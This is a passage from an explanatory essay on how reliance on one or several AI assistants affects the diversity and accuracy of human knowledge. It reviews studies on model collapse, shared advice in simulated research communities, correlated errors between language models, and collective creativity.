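A simpler possible explanation is that a model with less text to retrain on changes less in each round. Hodel and West tested this by retraining single models on smaller amounts of their own output, and found that the amount of text alone couldn't explain the difference. Using more copies didn't help by itself either, as two models that each trained on the full text still collapsed. Two models that trained on different parts of the text did better than two that trained on the same part. Pairing OPT-125M with GPT-2 also worked better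 than pairing two copies of either.

Even so, having more models slowed the decline without stopping it. The main experiment is harsher than reality, because it replaces all human writing after the first round. When the researchers put 10 percent original text back in each round, the decline slowed, although the number of models still made more difference. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using real and machine-made data and confirmed that developers can contain collapse if they manage the data well. A company that keeps its old human-written text therefore faces less risk from using a single model than the main experiment suggests.

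The experiment also provides little evidence about people. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia's wording, not whether the model's claims are true or how well its users reason. Hodel and West argue that collapsing models could narrow human knowledge, but no humans took part in the experiment. Someone who reasons well might notice that an assistant's answers were getting worse and stop using it.

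### Are rival assistants local aggregators?

Most people who use several assistants use general ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which hardly meet the conditions for local aggregators. Each answers questions on every subject, and none belongs to a community with first-hand knowledge of a particular topic. Hodel and West note that researchers often assume the big models all train on most of the accessible internet, though outsiders can't check. What people write with one assistant can also end up in the training data of the others. In this respect the market is more like the shuffled pool of text in Hodel and West's experiment than like separate channels.

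The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied comes much closer to being a community's own assistant, because it was trained on data from the company whose agents used it. But companies build such tools for particular jobs, and a second general-purpose chatbot doesn't give a community that kind of tool.

Competing general assistants are better described as several global aggregators, a case that Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future research, but the example with two groups at 0 and 10 can be extended to cover it. Suppose there are two AIs, and half of each group uses each one. If one AI has 80 percent of its training weight on the group at 10 and the other has 80 percent on the group at 0, their initial outputs are 8 and 2. The errors cancel, and people stay at 5 on average. If both AIs have 80 percent of their weight on the group at 10, both start at 8 and everyone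 settles at 6.5, as with a single AI.

Competition therefore helps in this example only if the assistants are skewed in different directions. Assistants trained on the same web pages may well share a skew. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that newer models give more varied answers than older ones, but still offer less variety than a web search.

Counting assistants would not reveal the problem. Hodel and West use Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology that accounts for each model's share. Four assistants with 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent of users count as only 1.8. But the measure counts every model as completely distinct, so the two AIs in the example count as two whether their errors cancel or are identical.

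## Research communities and creative groups that share one adviser

The people in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' model have all their evidence at the start and only need to combine it. Researchers and writers are still searching for good solutions, so early agreement has a further drawback for them, because once everyone uses the same method, nobody is likely to find a better one.

Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007) studied this cost with a computer simulation. Simulated people worked on a problem, and the less successful copied the more successful. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run than poorly connected ones. The paper compares the fast networks to the hare in the fable and the poorly connected ones to the tortoise. In a poorly connected network, people keep working on different solutions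 for longer, so the group tries more of the possibilities.

### Copying the best or copying the most common

Mason and Watts found the opposite in an experiment with real people, where efficient networks did better. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) produced both results in one simulation by changing only how the simulated people copied each other.

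In one simulation, 100 people look for the best setting of 15 switches, and the effect of each switch depends on how some of the others are set. At every step, each person looks at the solutions of three contacts and considers either the best or the most common one, depending on the rule. She adopts that solution if it beats her own, and otherwise tries flipping one switch.

Barkoczi and Galesic found that sparse networks performed better when people copied the best performer, while dense networks performed better when people copied the most common solution. They compared ten networks by diameter, the number of steps between the two people who are furthest apart. The correlation between diameter and average performance was 0.83 for copying the best performer and −0.77 for copying the most common solution.

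Conformity keeps a group searching because nearly everyone starts with a different solution. No single solution is the most common, so people have to experiment, and they begin copying only when several of their contacts have arrived at the same solution. People who copy the best performer can copy from the first step, and in a dense network they soon all have the same mediocre solution. On the complex problem, conformity did better in every network than copying the best performer.

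Real people could follow either rule, which may be why experiments disagree. Barkoczi and Galesic point out that Mason and Watts' participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three others shared. The dissertation *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation* tested teams in an online data science competition and found that less efficient networks did better on a complex problem, as Lazer and Friedman had predicted.

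### Two choices that pay off only together

An AI assistant that everyone consults shortens the routes between people, much as a dense network does. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated a scientific community with such an assistant. Like Barkoczi and Galesic, they used an NK landscape, a standard model of problems in which choices affect one another. N is the number of choices, and K is how many other choices affect the value of each one.

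A small example with invented scores shows the difficulty. A team developing a drug has software that can search for pills or injections, and the team can test the drug in patients' homes or in clinics.

| | Test in homes | Test in clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Search for pills | 60 | 30 |
| Search for injections | 20 | 100 |

A team that searches for pills and tests in homes scores 60. Changing only the software lowers its score to 20, and changing only the place lowers it to 30. A team that tries one change at a time will therefore stay at 60 and never find the combination that scores 100. If injections instead added 40 points wherever the team tested, the two choices would be separable, and the team could improve each without considering the other.

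In the full simulation, each of 100 teams makes 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives just over a million possible strategies. The AI can advise on the 10 choices that concern computing, such as how to predict a drug's chemical properties. The other 10 concern matters such as how to work with patients' communities. In the main version, the value of each choice depends on nine others, and each team has the expertise to change only 10 of its choices by itself.

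In every round, a team does one of three things:

1. It copies a neighbour, with a probability of 10 percent. It looks at the teams it has links with and takes over the whole strategy of the most successful one.
2. It asks the AI for advice on the ten computing choices.
3. It explores by changing one choice at random from those it has the expertise to change.

Fazelpour and colleagues set how often teams ask the AI. At a use rate of 25 percent, a team copies in 10 percent of rounds, asks the AI in 22.5 percent and explores in the remaining 67.5 percent. A team keeps a change only if it improves the team's score, but a rejected change still uses up the round.

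The first AI they tested gives everyone the same advice. It finds the most successful team in the community and passes on that team's ten computing choices. In the example, the best team searches for injections and tests in clinics, so the AI recommends injections. A team that tests in homes would fall from 60 to 20 by following this advice, so it rejects the advice and loses a round it could have used to explore.

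### When the same advice helps everyone

The results depend mostly on how separable the two halves of the problem are. Fazelpour and colleagues measure separability as the share of each choice's influences that lie in its own half, counting the choice itself as an influence. With ten influences on each choice, a share of 70 percent means about three lie in the other half.

When the share was at least 80 percent, uniform advice improved the community's final average score at low to moderate use, but the benefit shrank as teams asked more often. When the share was 70 percent or less, the advice made little difference at best and did harm at high use.

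Uniform advice also made the teams more alike while they searched. To measure variety, Fazelpour and colleagues counted the choices on which each pair of teams differed, averaged the counts across all pairs and summed the averages over the run. Uniform advice reduced this total by 25 percent on average. The reduction was larger on separable problems, where the advice helped, than on the others, where it didn't. A fall in variety therefore doesn't reliably show whether an adviser is doing harm, because teams also become more alike when they all adopt the same good choices.

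The harm had two causes. Teams that often accepted the AI's advice settled too early on the best strategy they had found so far, like Lazer and Friedman's hare. On problems that were hard to separate, teams mostly wasted rounds on advice that didn't suit them. They explored less, so their neighbours also had less to copy.

Fazelpour and colleagues compared less skilled teams, which could change 5 of the 20 choices by themselves, with more skilled teams, which could change 15. Both made large gains from uniform advice in the first tenth of the run. By the end, the less skilled communities still had a small advantage over similar communities without AI, while the more skilled ones had often fallen behind.

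This AI passes on the best performer's practice, and copying the best performer did badly in dense networks. A real language model may be more likely to recommend what is common in its training text. Conformity did well in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation, but that is weak evidence that a shared assistant would do well, because each person there looked at a different sample of three contacts. On complex problems, people did worse when they looked at nine. An assistant that summarises a whole field for everybody is more like giving them all the same very large sample.

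### Random advice and advice that fits the asker

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. With random advice, the AI picks one of the ten most successful teams at random each time and passes on that team's computing choices. With fitted advice, the AI looks at the whole strategy of the team asking for help and names the one computing choice that team would gain most by changing.

Random advice helped only on problems where uniform advice also helped. When the two halves of a problem were completely separate, random advice remained beneficial even at high use and slightly outperformed fitted advice. On less separable problems, it ranged from useless to harmful. Random advice gives people varied suggestions but doesn't account for each asker's situation. For example, the team that tests in homes gains nothing from hearing about a different successful team if that team also tests in clinics.

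Fitted advice helped on both kinds of problem, including those where uniform advice failed. An AI giving fitted advice would never advise the team that tests in homes to switch to injections. It would look for another change that improves on 60, such as a better way to predict the right dose. Because teams in different situations get different advice, at low use rates they remained as varied as teams without AI, or became slightly more varied.

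Unlike uniform advice, fitted advice also changes one choice instead of ten and can suggest something that no team has tried. To find out which difference mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues added an AI that copies all ten computing choices from an existing team, as uniform advice does, but picks the team whose choices work best with the asker's other ten. This AI did substantially better than uniform advice, so the fit itself matters.

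Advice between people shows the same pattern. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of 16 people who could either copy their best neighbour or ask their neighbours what they would try next in the asker's position. A sparse network did better when people mostly copied, while a fully connected network did better when they mostly asked for the next step. More connections are harmful if they spread finished solutions, but helpful if they spread ideas that people can apply to their own current solutions.

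Copying still helps spread good solutions through a group. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, groups that never copied found the best solutions, but most of their members never benefited from them. Groups that shared ideas first and copied later did well at both finding solutions and spreading them. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a related finding that networks which gradually grow denser can outperform any fixed network, because people explore independently before pooling what they find.

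### How far to trust the case for fitted advice

The simulation probably overstates the benefit of fitted advice. Fitted advice is based on the exact result of every possible change, even those no team has tried, while uniform advice only passes on what some team has already found. Fazelpour and colleagues call their design highly idealized. They also tested an AI that sometimes suggested a random change instead of the best one, and it did only slightly worse.

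The teams are idealized too, because they recognize bad advice immediately and lose only one round to it. If real research teams followed bad advice as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did, it would damage their work as well as waste their time, and the damage might go unnoticed for years. The simulation also leaves out the risk that an assistant that adapts to its users will confirm what they already believe.

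Good advice also doesn't make the simulated teams explore less, because the researchers fix how often they explore. In the knowledge-collapse model, by contrast, accurate advice on a person's own case reduces effort. Fazelpour and colleagues found that, for every type of AI, communities did best at an intermediate rate of use. They suggest that later work should examine whether each team has an incentive to consult the AI more often than is good for the community.

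Fitted advice helped considerably more when teams' expertise lay mostly in choices the AI couldn't advise on. A laboratory that gets excellent advice on data analysis would then do better to train people to work well with patients than to train more analysts.

### Writing with the same assistant

Experiments with people have mostly involved creative tasks. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to write very short stories or suggest hypotheses, for example about why stars might be disappearing one by one. Some people worked alone, some edited a draft by the language model Qwen3, and some wrote a draft for the model to finish. The researchers also collected answers from the model alone, to represent people who copy it. They gathered 50 answers for each combination of task and way of working.

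Human raters generally judged the answers better when the model was involved, but those answers were also more alike. People working alone blamed the missing stars on a passing cloud, aliens sucking out the stars' energy, or an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the model's answers involved a sheet or wave of dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Variety fell most when people just copied the model. It fell less when both contributed, when people could exchange ideas with the model, or when the model was one of several.

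Nguyen and colleagues calculated how variety would change as more of a population used the assistant. Variety is the average difference between two answers picked at random. Suppose two unassisted answers differ by 1.0 on average, two assisted answers by 0.5, and one of each by 0.9. If half the population uses the assistant, a quarter of the pairs are both unassisted, a quarter are both assisted and half are mixed. The variety is then

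0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83.

If nine in ten people use the shared adviser, variety falls to about 0.58. In this example, early users reduce variety less than later ones, because their answers still differ from those of the many people who work alone.

Individual users may not notice that their group's ideas are narrowing. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the group's ideas became more alike. In another study, people invented a toy from a brick and a fan, and nine of those using ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

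### Passing stories and guesses along

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had writers build on one another's stories, whereas people in Nguyen and colleagues' study never saw one another's work. They placed writers on a five-by-five grid and gave them all the same story, in which John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it behind the door. In each of 25 rounds, a new writer at every position chose a story from the neighbouring positions and elaborated on it. One grid contained only people, one only the language model GPT-4o, and one a mixture of both. The 879 people took part once each, and a separate group rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

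| Writers | Average creativity | Change in creativity from start to end | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.88 |
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| People and AI | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.86 |

Diversity here means how much the stories differ in wording. In the AI grid, it started high and fell by 0.03 as the stories drifted towards dreams and outer space. In the mixed grid, it started low, rose by 0.10 and ended highest of the three. Shiiku and colleagues explain that people kept John, the cat and the key in the stories while the AI continued to add new material.

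The mixture's stories were the most varied, but they had the lowest average rating for creativity, well below the AI grid's. Part of the variety may also come simply from combining two kinds of story. If two AI stories differ by 0.88 on average, two human stories by 0.82, and one of each by 0.95, an even mixture has a diversity of 0.90 without anyone becoming more inventive. The 25 positions over 25 rounds make 625 stories, exactly the number of people in the human condition, so there was apparently only one grid of each kind, the same weakness as in the 2014 experiment.

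In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran 200 games for each main condition, using a task with a right answer. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and each guess earned a score for how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten players, who made ten guesses each, and each new player saw the best guess so far. The experiment involved 503 people and two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1.

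| Players | Average best score in a round | Share of different words among a game's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 29% |

Groups of people scored between the mixed groups and Gemini alone, and they used a wider range of words than either. The AI groups stopped improving much after the fifth round. In 99 percent of rounds, Gemini alone mainly tried words close to the hint, whether the hint was good or bad. People tried words further from the hint when it was poor. The mixed groups improved quickly and kept improving, but groups of people had caught up with them by the last two rounds, so the mixed groups' advantage was speed, at least over ten rounds.

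Using a wider range of words did not guarantee a better score. People who made all 100 guesses alone had the widest range, at 86 percent, but scored lower than people who passed on their best guess. Making Gemini's output more random widened its range somewhat but did not raise its score. The models in both experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may search differently.

Factors other than AI can also make a community's solutions more alike. In the board game Go, according to Youngblood and colleagues, the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. This was long before any program could beat the best professionals. Anyone who attributes later uniformity to AI has to separate its effect from the effect of closer contact between players.

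### A varied group can have unskilled members

These studies all measure the quality or variety of what a group produces, but none tests whether a member performs better or worse alone afterwards. Li and colleagues come closest because they scored the people and the AI in mixed groups separately. The people did no better than those in all-human groups, while Gemini did much better than it had alone. The mixed groups improved mainly because people's guesses gave the AI better hints.

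Suppose ten engineering students each design a footbridge for a different site, using an assistant that fits its advice to each site. They hand in ten different, sound designs. But the number who can calculate the load on a bridge unaided falls from eight at the start of the year to three at the end, so the class has lost much of its skill even though its designs are still varied.

In another class, a lecturer teaches all ten students to calculate loads and gives them the same site. They all work out that one type of bridge is the cheapest and hand in nearly identical designs. The number who can do the calculation unaided has risen from three to eight, so the class has become more skilled even though its designs are less varied.

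Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation assumes that skill stays constant. At the end of nearly every run, all 100 teams use the same strategy, yet each can still change exactly the choices it could change at the start. This assumption could hide a real loss of skill. Suppose years of relying on uniform advice reduced a community's expertise from 15 choices per team to 5. It might still do slightly better than a community with expertise in only 5 choices per team and no AI, so the AI would appear to help. Someone would notice the loss only by comparing the community with what it could do before.

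## Whether several AI assistants amount to several independent sources

The teams in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation all consult the same AI, but real people can choose among several. ChatGPT still gets the largest share of use, though estimates of that share range from under half to over four fifths. The table's figures from two market research firms, Similarweb and Sensor Tower, come from *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), and a third firm's estimate comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

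| What the firm counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI websites, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Market share of AI assistant apps, end of May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website and app sessions across six chatbots, September 2026 (Graphite) | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The first row leaves out phone apps, which account for 83 percent of AI use worldwide according to Graphite's *Five Percent*. The last row includes them but counts sessions, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times. Use has become less concentrated, at least on websites. ChatGPT had about 76 percent of visits in June 2025, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026).

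The companies' own figures are also hard to compare. Schwartz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* that in November 2026 OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users and its search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's search volume. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two volumes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Google announced a billion users for Gemini in August, but that figure is monthly, so it includes anyone who opened the app once that month. It excludes the AI Mode in Google's search engine, which has over a billion monthly users of its own.

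Two website visits picked at random go to the same assistant about 38 percent of the time, based on Similarweb's traffic shares. Two sessions picked at random do so about two thirds of the time, based on Graphite's shares. If a colleague consults an assistant for a second opinion, it will therefore often be the same assistant that gave the first. If it is a different one, the value of the second opinion depends on whether the two assistants make different mistakes.

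### How much thirty answers are worth

Averaging several estimates cancels only the part of their errors that differs, as with the two AIs that were skewed in opposite directions. Statisticians describe how far errors overlap with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 when one source's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 when the errors rise and fall together exactly. The effective number of sources is how many fully independent sources would be worth as much as a given set of partly similar ones:

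effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The formula gives the number of independent sources, *n*, whose average would have the same error variance as the average of N correlated sources. If each source's error has variance *v*, the average of the independent sources has an error variance of *v*/*n*, and the average of the correlated sources has one of *v* × (1 + (N − 1) × r)/N. The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, r. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many sources a person adds.

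In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured these correlations for 15 freely downloadable models. They used 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of bricks in a cathedral. The models gave 2.5 million answers, each before seeing any other answer. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten because the true values ranged from very small to very large.

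| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 30 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 3 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.591 (answers from different models) | 1.4 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.906 (answers from one model) | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7 percent compared with asking it once. If the answers had scattered independently around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent. For example, if the true answer is 1,000 and a model's answers cluster closely around 100,000, averaging thirty of them gives a very precise estimate that is still about 100 times too high.

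Thirty answers from different models were worth more, but still fewer than two independent sources. Groups of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than groups of copies of one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than copies of its best model. Someone who knew which model was best could have done as well by asking only that one, though people choosing an assistant seldom know which is best.

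Even these effective numbers are slightly too high, because a correlation ignores any error that all the sources make on every question. In the main experiment, each of the 15 models gave estimates that were too high on average. The models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, as if drawn towards about a million, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a model's answers had in common. The rest could come from similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key. Mistakes in the key are not the main cause, since removing the suspicious questions changed little.

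The correlations were slightly lower on 500 questions from a school science competition (0.887 within a model and 0.557 between models). On a third set, which asked how many objects were in a container, the correlations were 0.733 and 0.368, so thirty different models were equivalent to about 2.6 independent sources. That figure is imprecise because the set had only 15 questions, but it suggests that the effective number of sources depends heavily on the task.

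### Letting the models talk

Models can also exchange answers before anyone averages them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that when copies of one model debated for three rounds, their answers ended up 93 percent closer together, but their shared error hardly changed. Someone watching such a debate would see disagreement turn into consensus and might well trust the result more without good reason.

Discussion between different models can make their estimates more accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate from a photograph how many disks were in a jar. The three models then discussed the number in short messages until they agreed. An individual model's average squared error, again in powers of ten, was 0.230. Averaging three models' estimates reduced it to 0.195, and discussion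 reduced it to 0.164.

Three independent and unbiased estimates would have reduced the error to about 0.077. By that standard, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent sources when their estimates were averaged and 1.4 after discussion. Discussion did not help groups of identical models, which fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's result. It did help mixed groups review research papers and forecast football matches. A mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.1 likewise did better than either model alone in Li and colleagues' word-guessing game. Rival models therefore contribute some different information, but three of them contribute much less than three independent sources would.

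### Better models make fewer mistakes but share more of them

The figure of 1.65 sources comes from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tested with their extended reasoning modes switched off. Today's leading assistants can look numbers up and so have less need to estimate them, which means the 1.65 figure can't be applied to them. Two assistants that search the web may share fewer errors, or they may repeat the same error from the same page.

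Greater accuracy doesn't seem to make models' errors more independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite 2025 studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues that found more strongly correlated errors among more capable language models. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found a related pattern among copies of one model. In their games, three copies each tried to infer a hidden fact about a teammate, such as which convention the teammate was following.

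| | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

When one copy of the weaker model was wrong, both of the others were also wrong about half the time, compared with about four times in five for the stronger model, Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is still clearly the better choice, because all three of its copies were wrong together less often. But its accuracy is a poor guide to how much consulting a second and third copy would protect against mistakes.

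Some of this overlap is expected as models improve. A better model no longer fails on the easier questions, so its remaining mistakes are on hard ones, where other models are also likely to fail. Beaumaster and Schrater note that researchers disagree about how much agreement to expect by chance when questions differ in difficulty. This dispute matters for explaining the overlap, but much less for someone who wants a second opinion, who still gets the same wrong answer twice when the question is hard.

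Shared errors can also be useful, as Beaumaster and Schrater show with two beliefs that are each right 80 percent of the time. If a plan needs both beliefs to be right, it fails 36 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 20 percent when the errors always coincide. If the plan needs only one right belief, it fails 4 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with shared ones. Someone who asks a second assistant to catch the first one's mistakes needs only one of them to be right, so shared errors do harm there.

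### The forecasting study

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked at rival companies' models and also asked whether people were picking up the models' errors. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events that had already been decided. If a model gave an event a 70 percent chance, its error was 0.7 if the event didn't happen and −0.3 if it did.

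The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs of models were at about 0.75. The average of 0.77 hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro writes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

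This conclusion is too strong, because much of the correlation is built into the measure. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and each tosses a coin to choose between 30 and 70 percent for each event. Half of the events happen. Both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are independent. To find out whether the models are unusually alike, we would need the same figure for individual human forecasters on the same questions.

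Spiro's other results imply that the models often disagreed. We can calculate from each model's accuracy, its average bias and the correlations that any two models' forecasts typically differed by 25 to 29 percentage points. We can also calculate the Brier score that the average of their forecasts would have received. This score is the mean squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
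|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 |
| Average of the three models | 0.150 |
| Metaculus forecasters combined | 0.084 |

Averaging the three models' forecasts would have beaten each model alone, so asking all three was worthwhile. But the improvement was modest, and the average was still much less accurate than the human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, which averaging cannot correct.

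Spiro tested whether human forecasters had moved towards the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The combined human forecast did move in the models' direction, but both it and the models' answers were also moving towards the truth as news came in. After Spiro adjusted for the outcome, people moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between their earlier forecast and the models'. The uncertainty range was from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

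The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so its result is compatible with either no influence or a small one. Even the later forecasts date from around February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and none of the three models in the study existed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and a few people who copied a chatbot would barely affect the group's median.

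Spiro then compared human and model biases across five subject areas. The patterns were similar on questions from before ChatGPT (r = 0.87) but not on later ones (r = −0.28), which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned their biases from people. That is plausible, but five subject areas are too few to establish it, and only 60 questions came from the later period.

### Essays and metaphors

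A request for an essay or a metaphor has no single right answer, so researchers measure how much the answers vary instead of how their errors overlap. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, split 1.7 million answers from 27 models into separate claims about the world. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and models that could draw on web search results made more varied claims. These results describe the variety within each model's answers, which doesn't establish how much models differ from each other. Two companies' models could each give repetitive answers and still differ from each other, or each give varied answers made up of the same claims.

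*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared metaphors written by people with metaphors written by three models from different companies. Each model imitated every participant, using details such as their age, education and first language. All three models' sets of metaphors were less varied than any of the human sets, and the most varied reached about 75 percent of the variety of people writing without AI. Since each set came from one model, the experiment can't show how varied a mixture of metaphors from different models would be.

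The results for human writers suggest that variety depends on when people turn to an assistant. People who received ideas from an AI produced more similar metaphors than people who had no AI. Those who thought of their own metaphor first and then used AI to help explain it showed no detectable loss of variety in their metaphors, though their explanations became more similar in style. But writers who took the AI's ideas generally got higher creativity ratings, so individuals have a reason to get ideas from AI even though doing so makes the group's work more alike.

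### Asking three or five advisers at once

All of this concerns how alike the assistants are. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested what seeing several of them does to a person. They recruited 348 people online for three prediction tasks:

- whether someone in a US census profile from around 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year
- whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
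- whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again

People first made a prediction alone. Then they saw advice from one, three or five AIs, one after another, each with a short explanation, and made a final prediction. People who saw advice from three AIs did better than those who saw it from one, but those who saw it from five did no better than those who saw it from three.

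When the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to take the advice. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba made panels of three advisers sound more human. People found these panels more useful in some tasks, but on average felt no more pressure to conform.

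Each adviser was a decision tree, a small program that sorts cases with a series of simple rules, rather than a chatbot. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations. The researchers chose trees that were right on exactly 70 percent of the test cases but got different cases wrong. People could not ask questions, and the tasks were hard enough that people working alone would get 60 to 70 percent right. People may react differently to a disagreement when they consult an assistant that nearly always does better than they do.

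Whether to trust a consensus depends on how independent the advisers are. The table shows this for three advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. The middle row uses the correlation between different models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment. It assumes that all three advisers give one shared answer 59 percent of the time and answer independently otherwise.

| Three advisers | How often all agree | How often they are right when they agree |
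|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 37% | 93% |
| Correlation of 0.59 | 74% | 75% |
| Identical | 100% | 70% |

A person who sees three independent advisers agree has good reason to be confident. If the advisers are as alike as the models in the middle row, they agree twice as often, but their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one adviser's opinion. The two kinds of agreement look the same, so people who have learned from experience with human advisers that a consensus is usually right will trust three similar assistants too much.

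Disagreement is useful for the same reason. In the first two rows, when two of these advisers say yes and one says no, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, so the dissent is a good reason to treat the question as open. A second assistant with a different answer might have led some of Shaw and Nave's participants to do the algebra. But similar assistants seldom disagree on the questions where a warning would help most.

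### Different assistants for different people, or several for each person

"Many assistants" can mean that different people use different assistants or that each person compares several. These arrangements affect a population differently. Suppose three assistants each get 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right. People who use one assistant always follow its advice, and people who compare all three always follow the majority.

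| | Everyone uses the same assistant | A third of people use each assistant | Everyone compares all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, independent errors | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Questions everyone gets wrong, independent errors | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Average accuracy, correlation of 0.59 | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Questions everyone gets wrong, correlation of 0.59 | 10% | 6% | 7% |

When everyone compares the same three assistants, each person is more accurate, but if the combined answer is wrong, everyone is wrong. Giving people different assistants leaves average accuracy unchanged, as in the earlier example with ten. If the errors are independent, someone almost always has the right answer, but the others benefit only if they can see that answer and check it. When the errors have a correlation of 0.59, both arrangements lose most of their advantage over a single assistant.

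The evidence on correlated errors applies to both arrangements because it concerns the assistants, not how people use them. Market shares are relevant mainly to the first arrangement. They don't measure how common the second is, since a 24 percent share for Gemini could mean that a quarter of people use only Gemini or that most people use it for a quarter of their questions. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment is relevant to the second arrangement, as is the finding that the average of three models' forecasts would have been more accurate than any one model's forecast. The case for local aggregators supports neither arrangement if the assistants are all general ones.

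Having people use different assistants is unlikely to protect their own reasoning. A pupil who copies her homework from Claude gets no more practice than a classmate who copies from ChatGPT, even if their mistakes differ. Comparing several assistants could help, because someone who sees two different answers has to choose between them, and the best way to choose is often to work through the problem. But they can also choose the most common answer, or the one from the assistant they trust most, without working through the problem.

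In the 2014 study, though, seeing conflicting answers did not detectably improve people's first answers to the next problem. Tsuchiya and Baba's findings concern final predictions, which people made with the advice in front of them. But everyone also predicted alone before seeing the advice on each case. Comparing those first predictions early and late in the session, for panels of one, three and five, would be an easy way to look for learning.

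A better test would randomly assign people to practise with no assistant, one assistant or three, then retest everyone without assistants on new problems that day and a week later. The researchers would also have to control how often the three assistants disagree. If the assistants were nearly always right and shared most of their remaining mistakes, people with three would hardly ever see a disagreement and would have little more reason to think than people with one.
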